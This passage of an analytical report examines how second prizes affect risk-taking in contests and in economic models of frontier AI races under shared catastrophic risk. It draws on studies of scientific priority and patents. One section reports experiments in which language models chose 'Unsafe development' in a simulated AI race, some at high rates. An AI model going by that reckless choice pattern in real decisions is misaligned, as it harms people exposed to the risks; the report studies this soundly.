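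With a second prize of 40 for completing the project, the safe plan is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40 = 43, while the gamble is still worth 15. The safe plan is better whenever such a prize is above about 10.5.

A consolation payment of 40 doesn't have this effect, because the company also receives it after a failed gamble. The gamble is then worth 49 and the safe plan 43, so the gamble's advantage shrinks from 10 to 6. Only a payment as large as the first prize would remove that advantage.

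### Hail Marys

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies this choice over a whole race. The title refers to a long, desperate throw by a losing American football team in the last seconds of a game. In the model, two contestants can see each other's progress. Each pays a running cost to stay in the race and cannot return after leaving. The safe move advances a contestant at a steady pace, while the risky move adds random swings and may be faster or slower on average. The leader may succeed at any moment, winning the prize and ending the race.

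A follower that stays in the race takes the risky move, however low the move's average return, because it is hoping for a lucky result that closes the gap. If both contestants played safe, the gap would never change and the leader would win, so the follower would do better to quit than to keep paying its running costs.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, staying in costs 15 a year, the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year, and contestants discount the future at 0.1 a year. The risky move is as fast as the safe one on average, but over a year it typically gains or loses a year's worth of progress. By Liu's equations, the follower keeps making the risky move until it is 0.93 years of steady work behind, then quits. If the prize is 250, it quits at 1.84 years behind. If the prize is 100 but the swings are half as large, it quits at 0.46 years. As the swings shrink towards zero, so does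 the gap at which the follower quits, which reproduces the earlier result that any head start can end a race.

The leader never takes the risky move if it is no better than the safe move on average, and both contestants always take it if it is much better. If it is only somewhat better, the leader plays safe while the race is close but gambles when the follower is about to give up. A good outcome would then make the follower quit, and a bad one would still leave the follower well behind. Liu calls this a pre-emptive motive.

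Liu then lets the follower succeed too, at a lower rate than the leader, and pays the loser a prize if it is still in the race when the other contestant succeeds. If the follower in the example succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year and the winner takes all 100, a year in second place earns 10 on average and costs 15, so the follower stays only while it has a good enough chance of catching up. Moving more than 25 of the prize to the loser raises the follower's average earnings above 15 a year, so it never quits.

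An organiser with a smaller budget can't achieve this. With a budget of 60, even an equal split brings the follower only 12 a year. Winner-take-all then keeps the follower in the race longest, because it makes catching up worth the most. In this example, winner-take-all is best for budgets between 50 and 75, and sharing is best between 75 and 150. Below 50 even the leader would quit, and above 150 the follower stays however the organiser divides the money. These ranges illustrate Liu's result that winner-take-all is optimal only when the budget is small. In a growing market, adding a second prize of about 17 to a first prize of 100 would be enough to keep the follower in.

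Liu's organiser wants success as soon as possible, and two contestants succeed sooner than one. In the example, the expected wait is 2.5 years with both in the race and 3.3 years with the leader alone.

The loser's prize keeps the follower in the race but doesn't make it more careful. The prize is the same whether the follower is just behind or far behind, so the follower still has no reason to protect its position. Recklessness doesn't harm the organiser in this model, because the rate of success depends on who is ahead, not on how much progress either contestant has made.

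### When contestants choose their own luck

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) is much more favourable to winner-take-all. In its model, contestants choose how much effort to make and how widely luck spreads their results around that effort. One example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a contest to find the best locomotive. One entrant was horse-powered and fairly predictable, while another had a new design that might have been extremely powerful or failed completely.

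In *Turning Up the Heat*, sharing the prize raised effort because a single large prize made effort vary more, which raises its average cost when costs are convex. Contestants who can choose how much risk to take avoid this extra cost. Suppose the cost of effort is its square and a contestant wants results of 0 and 10 equally often. Switching between efforts of 0 and 10 costs 50 on average. A steady effort of 5 on a design that is equally likely to fail or do twice as well as expected gives the same results and costs only 25.

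This removes the advantage of sharing. In the earlier example with three contestants, a budget of 100 and squared costs, each contestant now makes an effort of about 4.1 whether the winner takes everything or first and second place get 50 each, but the expected best result is 7.3 with a single prize and 5.5 with two. Kim and colleagues prove that no other split produces more average effort than winner-take-all when costs are convex, concave, or switch once from one to the other. They add that an organiser who dislikes variable results may still prefer to share the prize.

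The two papers differ mainly in who is competing and what the organiser wants. Kim and colleagues' contestants are identical and choose once, at the same time, so nobody is behind and nobody can quit later. Their organiser wants effort, and last place always gets nothing, so a contest between two has no second prize to vary. Liu's contestants start apart, and the organiser is concerned that one of them may leave. Kim and colleagues' gambles also leave the average result unchanged, whereas Liu's follower will accept a gamble that slows it down on average. Liu's assumptions fit a race with a clear laggard better.

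### How prizes change the size of a gamble

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) isolates risk-taking by fixing each contestant's average result. Identical contestants can spread their results around that average however they like, as long as no result is below zero. The table applies the paper's formulas to three contestants who each average 10.

| First, second and third prize | Range of results | Median result | Standard deviation |
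|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 and 0 | 0 to 30 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 100, 40 and 0 | 0 to 21.4 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| 100, 100 and 0 | 0 to 15 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| 100, 40 and 40 | 0 to 30 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

When only the winner is paid, contestants accept many poor results in exchange for an occasional very good one. With three contestants, paying 40 to second place only reduces the spread of results by almost a third. Paying 40 to both losers doesn't change the spread, because risk-taking depends only on how much a contestant can gain above the lowest prize.

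Paying last place can even increase risk-taking. Suppose four contestants compete for prizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the organiser moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one. The prizes are now more equal, but contestants gamble more because they lose less by finishing last. With only two contestants, Fang and colleagues' formulas give the same spread for any pair of unequal prizes.

Fang and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory, where subjects used an on-screen tool to set the odds of each possible result. More top-heavy prizes led subjects to spread their results more widely and to favour long shots. Adding contestants without adding winners' prizes had the same effect. Enlarging a contest while keeping the same proportion of winners did not widen the spread as the model predicted, although results did cluster more around a few levels. No statistically significant change contradicted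 the model. They also cite evidence that mutual funds took less risk between 2000 and 2008, as the rewards for a high ranking became less top-heavy.

### An AI race played for money

Those subjects all had the same average result, so the experiment didn't test whether being behind makes people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked at this directly. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

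- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point.
- If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

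Under these rules, two reckless players score much lower than two cautious ones at the higher caps. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe average 61 if the cap is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent, and 7 if it is 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time with the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time with both the 60 and 90 percent caps, so the planned comparison between the two higher caps showed no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices.

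The findings about being behind come from exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). If the player had just chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

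The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. A rival's most recent choice predicted a player's next choice more reliably. When a player had chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80 percent.

The data also can't separate the effect of a player's position from the player's existing tendency to take risks. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so reckless players tend to be in front. The rules give players who expect to lose another reason to choose Unsafe, since it pays more each round and a loser can't suffer a setback.

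### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this game and versions of it with three to five players. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people.

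Being behind had no consistent effect. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, with 63 percent Unsafe when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because Unsafe choices put a player in front. When the prompt didn't describe the executive's attitude to risk, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring had a far larger effect than position, raising Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

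It's also doubtful that all the models kept track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. This model was not among those compared with people, and those models may have understood the game better, but their choices are weak evidence about how a company would reason.

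Neither AI race experiment varied the second prize. Players who didn't win kept their small round payments but received none of the 100-point prize unless they tied. The experiments show only how people and language models behave when the winner takes the whole prize. A useful follow-up would pay the runner-up 40 points, with and without the risk of losing them in a setback.

### Staying in and playing safe

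The example of the company from the start of this section shows why such a test would need both versions. Suppose the company must now spend 20 to stay in the race. The table gives the value of each choice after subtracting that cost.

| What the loser gets | Quit | Safe plan | Gamble | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −15 | −5 | Quit |
| 40, whatever it does | 40 | 23 | 29 | Quit |
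| 40 if it is still in the race at the end | 0 | 23 | 29 | Stay and gamble |
| 40 if it completes the project | 0 | 23 | −5 | Stay and play safe |

A second prize can keep a laggard in the race while making it less reckless, but this depends on what the prize rewards. Paying the company to complete the project keeps it in and makes it careful, whereas paying it just to remain, as Liu's organiser does, adds a reckless competitor that would otherwise have left. If staying in cost 10 instead of 20, the company would stay and gamble even under winner-take-all, so a prize for completing the project would make the race safer without adding a competitor.

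If a laggard must finish the project to get second prize, the prize makes it careful only about risks that threaten its chance of finishing. Suppose first prize is worth 100 and second prize 40, and the company can raise its chance of coming first from 5 to 15 percent by skipping safety tests. If it would otherwise still finish second, skipping the tests is worth 49 on average and doing them is worth 43, before subtracting the cost of staying in the race, so the company skips them. The second prize would discourage this only if an accident could make the company lose that prize too.

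## Models of AI races with shared prizes and shared danger

Some accidents would leave no second prize for anyone. If a developer lost control of a very powerful AI system, the damage might reach everyone, including its rivals. Economists who model AI races therefore include the risk of such a catastrophe as a shared hazard. This risk gives all competitors a reason to want a slower race, but a competitor that slows down alone falls behind, and its rivals can still cause the catastrophe.

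Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) with the first formal model of this problem. In that model, teams cut back on safety to get ahead, and the danger grows when they know more about one another's progress. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) modelled the race as an all-pay contest and added an intermediate prize, which makes it more likely that someone reaches the final goal. Several models from 2026 give the loser some reward, so they can be used to test whether a larger reward for second place slows the leader.

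### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the mental work people do. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

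leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever (1 − 2S)qV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. If a safe system is worth 25 to the leader and the follower gets no share, the leader expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −20. Each state would rather deploy than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither did.

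Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 37.5, where the leader starts to break even. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe raises the upper end to 62.5 but leaves the lower end at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

Sharing the prize can close the region. Leading becomes better than following at

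V = I / ((1 − 2S)q),

and the leader breaks even at

V = (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q).

The region disappears when these two values are equal, which requires I(1 − S) = (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − q)D). Solving for S gives

S* = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D).

In the example, S* is 20/50, or 40 percent, and both values are then 62.5. The leader and the follower each have an expected payoff of zero at S*, so it is also the point where deployment starts to benefit the two states combined. S* rises as the catastrophe gets worse, but it never reaches 50 percent.

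In Tan's model, this remedy works as a consolation payment, which depends on the follower collecting its share for nothing. With a 40 percent share and a system worth 25, the leader expects −18 and the follower −12, so each state prefers to come second. If the follower had to spend another 10 to collect, its expected share of 8 would not be worth the expense. It would then expect −20, and each state would again prefer to go first.

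Each state must also trust its rival's safety work as much as its own. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Even with an equal split, a state then expects 0.4V − 30 from leading and 0.35V − 30 from following, so it still wants to go first. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the state that worries more about a catastrophe may also hurry more.

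Each state's expectation that the other will deploy also matters. If a state were sure that its rival would wait, it could wait too and get zero instead of −10. Tan starts from a race already under way and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states first choose whether to race. In that model, a bad enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable.

### Two states that can pause

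Roussel and colleagues also let states choose whether to race. Their model has two states developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant mental work. If a state wins safely, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses to work on safety can still win, and its system would then be safe, but its chance of winning is lower if its rival races.

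Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and W is how much more the state values winning than losing safely. When the loser gets more, W is smaller and the state gains less from racing, but the 15 percent risk of catastrophe stays the same. A less severe catastrophe is then enough to make pausing worthwhile.

The table applies their formulas to a case with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, and gives the smallest C at which a state prefers to pause. In the last two rows, the front-runner has a 90 percent chance of winning if both states do the same thing.

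| Who is deciding | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal states, if the other pauses | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| One of two equal states, if the other races | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| The front-runner, if the laggard races | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The laggard, if the front-runner pauses | 3.7 | 1.8 |

When C is between the values in the first two rows, each of two equal states will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Paying the loser 0.4 makes a joint pause possible even when a catastrophe is only 0.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But until C reaches 4.9, each state still has to trust the other to pause.

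An unequal race can end with only the leader pausing. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 2 and the loser gets nothing. If the laggard races, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 67 percent but removes the risk that the leader itself causes a catastrophe. The leader pauses because it expects 0.57 from pausing and 0.47 from racing. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The laggard races because it expects 0.18 from racing and 0.10 from pausing.

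A second prize of 0.4 is just enough to stop this laggard, which would then expect 0.45 from racing and 0.46 from pausing. If the catastrophe is milder, with C at 0.5, both states race when the loser gets nothing, and a second prize of 0.4 stops only the leader. A much smaller second prize can therefore be enough to slow the leader than to slow the laggard, because the leader already has a good chance of winning and gains less from racing.

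In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when one state succeeds. They acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system, which would affect both the states' choices and the danger. A second prize that the loser had to earn by completing its own dangerous project would encourage this. The world would then run the risk twice, and the calculations in the table leave out the second risk.

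### What a lab keeps when it loses

In both of these models, a state makes a single decision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies choosing how fast to work during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing.

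Gan divides a lab's reward into two parts. A single lab, usually one that finishes early, wins a commercial prize G. Every lab that completes the takeoff also keeps a value B if no catastrophe occurs. The winner gets G + B and each other lab gets B, so B is the second prize and G is the reward gap.

Suppose N equal labs are working at the same pace and one of them considers finishing a month later. The delay affects it in three ways:

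- Safety research has another month to make progress before the lab's most dangerous work. If a month's delay by every lab would lower the total hazard by h, a delay by this lab alone lowers it by h/N.
- The lab gets its reward a month later, which costs it a fraction r of that reward.
- The lab falls a month behind. If each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by eᵏ, it loses about k(N − 1)/N² of its chance of winning.

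To compare the last cost with the others, multiply the lost chance by G and divide by the lab's expected reward, G/N + B. This gives k(N − 1)m/N, where m = G/(G + NB) is the contested prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. The lab accepts the delay if h/N is at least r + k(N − 1)m/N, or

h ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)m.

Gan's main example has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent a month, k at 7.5 percent and m at one half. A lab then accepts a month's delay only if it would lower the cumulative hazard, H, by at least about 8.3 percentage points. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A rule that slowed all three labs together would be worth adopting if it lowered H by just 0.25 points, because no lab would fall behind the others and the labs would count the whole benefit.

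When the contested prize's share falls from 50 to 25 percent and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops from 8.3 to 4.5. The labs cut research from 50 to 8.4 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. The takeoff period lengthens from 18 to about 29 months.

Labs can slow down even if the reward gap doesn't shrink. Suppose three labs compete for a prize of 60 and each keeps 20 regardless, so the winner gets 80 and the others get 20. If each lab instead keeps 60, the winner gets 120 and the others get 60. The gap is still 60, but the contested prize has fallen from one half of the total rewards to one quarter. In the ordinary two-person lottery contest, this change would not affect effort. Here the labs slow down because going faster raises the risk of losing everything, and each lab now has more to lose.

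For the same reason, doubling both prizes doesn't change the labs' pace, whereas it doubled spending in the ordinary lottery. It doubles both what a lab could gain and what it could lose. In Gan's model, a growing market slows the race only if the value each lab keeps grows faster than the prize they compete for.

### How rivals respond when one lab slows down

If one lab slows down on its own, its rivals become more likely to win. This gives them a reason to slow down too, because they now have a larger expected reward to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more equal labs, the slowdown also gives rivals a reason to speed up, because a little extra speed now raises a rival's chance of winning by more than it did before.

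Gan shows that when one of N labs exercises a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the contested prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the threshold is a prize three times the kept value. The main example uses exactly this ratio, so a little restraint by one lab doesn't change the others' speed.

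A larger kept value can therefore slow the whole race but also make one lab's restraint less effective. When the contested prize's share is 25 percent, the prize equals the kept value, and if one lab slows slightly, its rivals will speed up.

Larger cuts have a different effect in the main example. If one lab cuts the share of its computing power spent on research from 50 percent to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to 6 percent if all three labs cut research to almost nothing.

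In Gan's model, requiring more safety work also makes labs race faster. Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every lab's computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which offsets part of the reduction in risk.

These numbers illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set k so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The division of the reward into contested and kept parts is also an assumption. If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule. If safety knowledge doesn't grow during a delay, slowing down brings no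 benefit and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

### Profits that rise and fall with progress

Gan's labs keep the same value however fast they work, apart from the cost of waiting for it. A company selling AI might instead have to keep improving its product to hold on to its customers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build this into a race between two firms. If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability A′, its profit at any moment is

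exp(αA − βA′).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. Developing faster costs no money. Each firm can change its speed at any time, within a range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a fixed speed g < 1. There is no risk unless that firm is above the threshold, when a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

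In the cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. It adds no danger until then, because only the most capable system creates risk. The leader may pause or advance only as fast as the threshold, even though it will lose its lead. Once the firms are level, both keep pace with the threshold.

The leader slows down because it expects the laggard to stop racing once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the safety threshold and the laggard intends to race forever. The leader then races, because racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit and waiting for the laggard is worth 0.3396. The leader may also race if it is so far above the threshold that safety would take a long time to catch up.

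Suppose the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever either firm is above the threshold. Two firms that advance with the threshold see their profits grow at g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the disaster rate λ. Advancing with the threshold is better for both if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing can remain an equilibrium even when this is true. A leader whose rival never stops racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by staying on the threshold, and avoids the disaster rate λ while it does so. It therefore keeps racing if

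λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

The rival's effect, β, doesn't appear in the second condition because the rival advances either way.

Fudenberg and Koh draw no conclusion about β, but their formulas imply a surprising one. The table uses α = 2 and g = 0.5.

| Damage from the rival's progress, β | Leader's profit relative to the laggard's, with a lead of 0.1 | Both firms can hold back if λ is at least | Both firms can race if λ is at most |
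|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.8 | 1.46 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

When β is small, second place pays nearly as well as first, but the firms will hold back together only at a higher risk of disaster. With a disaster rate of 0.7, they can agree to hold back if β is 1 but not if it is 0.2. This is because rivals do each other little damage when β is small, so both can grow and they give up more by holding back. When β is large, each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's, so they give up little by slowing down together.

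This is consistent with Gan's result because the two models improve second place in different ways. In Gan's model, a larger kept value gives every lab more to protect but doesn't add a reward for speed. A smaller β improves second place and also makes the whole market grow faster as the firms advance. So a profitable second place could slow a race or speed it up, depending on whether the profits come from holding an existing position or from continued progress.

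Joint restraint also depends on firms seeing each other's progress in time to respond. If a firm can hide new systems until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, and that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint can be sustained only if the delay before release is short enough.

### The number of companies

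If a profitable second place keeps a laggard in the market, it also increases the number of companies racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share spent on speed, which raises the danger. The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, much as Tan's states do.

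Gan finds something similar when each additional lab brings its own computing power. Two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to research, three devote 50 percent and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. With more labs, each takes into account less of the danger it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from. For these figures, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger instead, labs may work more slowly as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

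An earlier model by Polborn (2025), which begins with the American and German nuclear projects of 1942, gives the opposite result. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are equilibria. The two papers share an author, but their results differ because the effect of one more company depends on how the model connects speed to danger.

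Companies might also delay deployment to learn from a rival's mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long to benefit from what others try first. A trailing company has less reason to hurry if it can still earn well after watching the leader.

### Testing the windfall clause

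A windfall clause is a pledge to share extraordinary profits from AI. Tan credits the idea to O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) and treats the clause as a treaty that gives the loser a share S of the prize. This share is a consolation payment to the laggard, unlike market revenue, which is a second prize the laggard earns.

In a simple example, a trailing company must spend 10 to stay in a race for a prize of 100, and has a 20 percent chance of winning if it stays. The probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if both companies continue and 10 percent if the trailing company drops out, because the leader can then take more time. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

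| What the loser gets | Laggard expects from quitting | Laggard expects from staying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | Stay |
| 40 of the winner's 100, under a pledge | 36 | 25.2 | Quit |
| 40 in sales if it stays, with the winner still getting 100 | 0 | 31.6 | Stay |

The laggard leaves the race under the pledge, which halves the probability of catastrophe. Market revenue makes staying more attractive but does not change the danger. If the laggard had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would quit when the loser got nothing but stay when the loser earned market revenue.

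A pledge also gives the laggard a stake in the leader's safety, because the laggard collects its share only if no catastrophe occurs. Tan argues that if monitoring shows a laggard that the leader is about to finish, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system as a last resort, and that a share of the prize makes this less tempting.

The pledge in the example could be much smaller than Tan's 40 percent. Any amount above about 14 would make the laggard quit. At 15, the leader would expect 76.5 before its own costs, compared with 64 if the laggard stayed, so both companies would gain from the agreement. But an agreement that pays a competitor to leave a market is likely to raise competition-law objections, even if its purpose is safety.

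It's also unclear who would make the winner pay. The case for a pledge is strongest when the winner would dominate everyone else, but a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. A laggard that doubts it will be paid has the same reason to race as before. The pledge must also specify who counts as a loser, since paying any rival could attract companies that never intended to compete.

If the profits went to the public instead of the losing side, the pledge would need to be larger. In Tan's example, giving 40 percent to the loser raises the value at which a state deploys from 12.5 to 62.5. Giving money to the public would take 80 percent to have the same effect, because it reduces the winner's payoff without increasing the loser's.

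### Why these results differ from contest design

Contest designers often use second prizes to keep trailing competitors working, but in most of these models of AI races, a larger reward for second place slows the race. The table shows what the loser must do in each model to receive that reward.

| Model | Players | What the loser gets | What it must do to collect | Effect of a better second place |
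|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Two states | A share of the prize | Nothing | Removes the rush to deploy if the share is large enough |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | 1 − W | Nothing | Makes pausing worthwhile for less severe catastrophes |
| Gan | Two or more labs | The value each lab keeps | Complete the takeoff, with no bill for research | Slows every lab |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Profit from its own capability | Stay capable, with no bill for development | Makes joint restraint harder if it comes from a smaller β |

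In all four models, a laggard pays nothing to stay in the race, so it never has to decide whether second place is worth the expense. The models therefore show how the prize affects competitors that are certain to stay, but not whether it would retain one that would otherwise quit. The aim also differs from that of a contest designer, who usually wants more effort, because extra speed in these races adds to the danger.

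Gan's results for different numbers of labs give a rough idea of what happens when a lab can leave the race. The last row of the table estimates the case where a third lab stays only if the second-place prize is large, by interpolating between those results.

| Labs in the race | Contested prize relative to the value each lab keeps | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Three times as large | 75% |
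| Two | Three times as large | 53% |
| Three | Equal | 49% |
| Two | Equal | About 35% |

If all three labs would have stayed in the race anyway, raising the kept value until it equals the contested prize lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. If the third lab would otherwise have left, the same change lowers the probability only from 53 to 49 percent, because keeping a third competitor in the race cancels most of the gain. The probability falls to about 35 percent only if the third lab still leaves and the two remaining labs have more to lose. But the third lab has no reason to leave if it must stay to collect the kept value.

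## What second place has earned in science, medicines and frontier AI

The models of AI races had to assume how much a loser keeps. Researchers have measured this in a few real races, though each measure captures only part of the payoff. For scientists the measure is mainly citations, and in patent races it is whether the loser continues. For AI companies it is mostly revenue, which can be large even when the company loses money.

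### Being second to a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. There is one right answer for each protein, so the second paper on it mostly confirms the first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested whether the winner therefore gets nearly all the credit, by finding teams that had finished the same work independently.

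Journals require teams to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish. The archive hides the structure until about the publication date, usually two to six months later. If a second team uploads the same structure while the first is hidden, both teams have completed the project without seeing each other's upload. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, and counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner.

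The winner was hard to predict, and highly ranked laboratories sometimes lost to low-ranked ones. Hill and Stein also adjusted for differences between the teams, so their estimates should mostly reflect finishing order rather than ability.

| Outcome | Effect of finishing second |
|---|---|
| Publishing the paper at all | 2.6% less likely |
| Publishing in a top-ten journal | Nearly 20% less likely |
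| Citations to the paper | 21% fewer |
| Reaching the most-cited tenth of that year's papers | 24% less likely |
| Still uploading structures five years later | About 6% less likely |
| Citations to the scientist's later work | 20% fewer |

If the winning paper gets 100 citations, the losing paper gets about 79, or 44 percent of their combined total. The difference shrinks to 4 percent when Hill and Stein account for the journal each paper appeared in. Editors therefore seem to create most of the reward for being first by reserving the best journals for new results. After losing a race, beginners get 34 percent fewer citations to their later work, and veterans get 16 percent fewer.

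Scientists expect second place to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 scientists who had published papers on protein structures and compared their answers with the archive.

| | What scientists expected | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

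The lottery formula implies that two rivals who believe the prizes are 100 and 41 will spend almost three times as much as two who know they are 100 and 79. Citations aren't money, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a generous second prize slows a race only if the contestants expect it. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first made scientists rush and lowered the quality of their work. They could check this even for projects that never led to a paper because the archive holds quality measurements for every structure, as Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* explains.

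The 79 citations are a reward for work the losing team had already done. Most of Hill and Stein's results leave out teams that heard about a rival's success earlier and gave up. They also looked separately at teams that lost after collecting their data but before uploading a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams that lost at the last moment. They used the time to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, and they often built on the winner's result, so coming second gave them information as well as a smaller reward.

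Reputation can matter more than finishing first. When a well-known laboratory beats an obscure one, it gets 65 percent of the two papers' citations. When the obscure laboratory wins, it gets only 46 percent, so the well-known laboratory gets more citations despite finishing second.

### Losing at the patent office

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on the same day, and few people now remember Gray. But *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2019) looked at many patent races and found that winner and loser typically both get patents. The law lets only one inventor own a given claim, so the two differ over the part of the invention that both claimed. Thompson and Kuhn call this "Winner Takes More".

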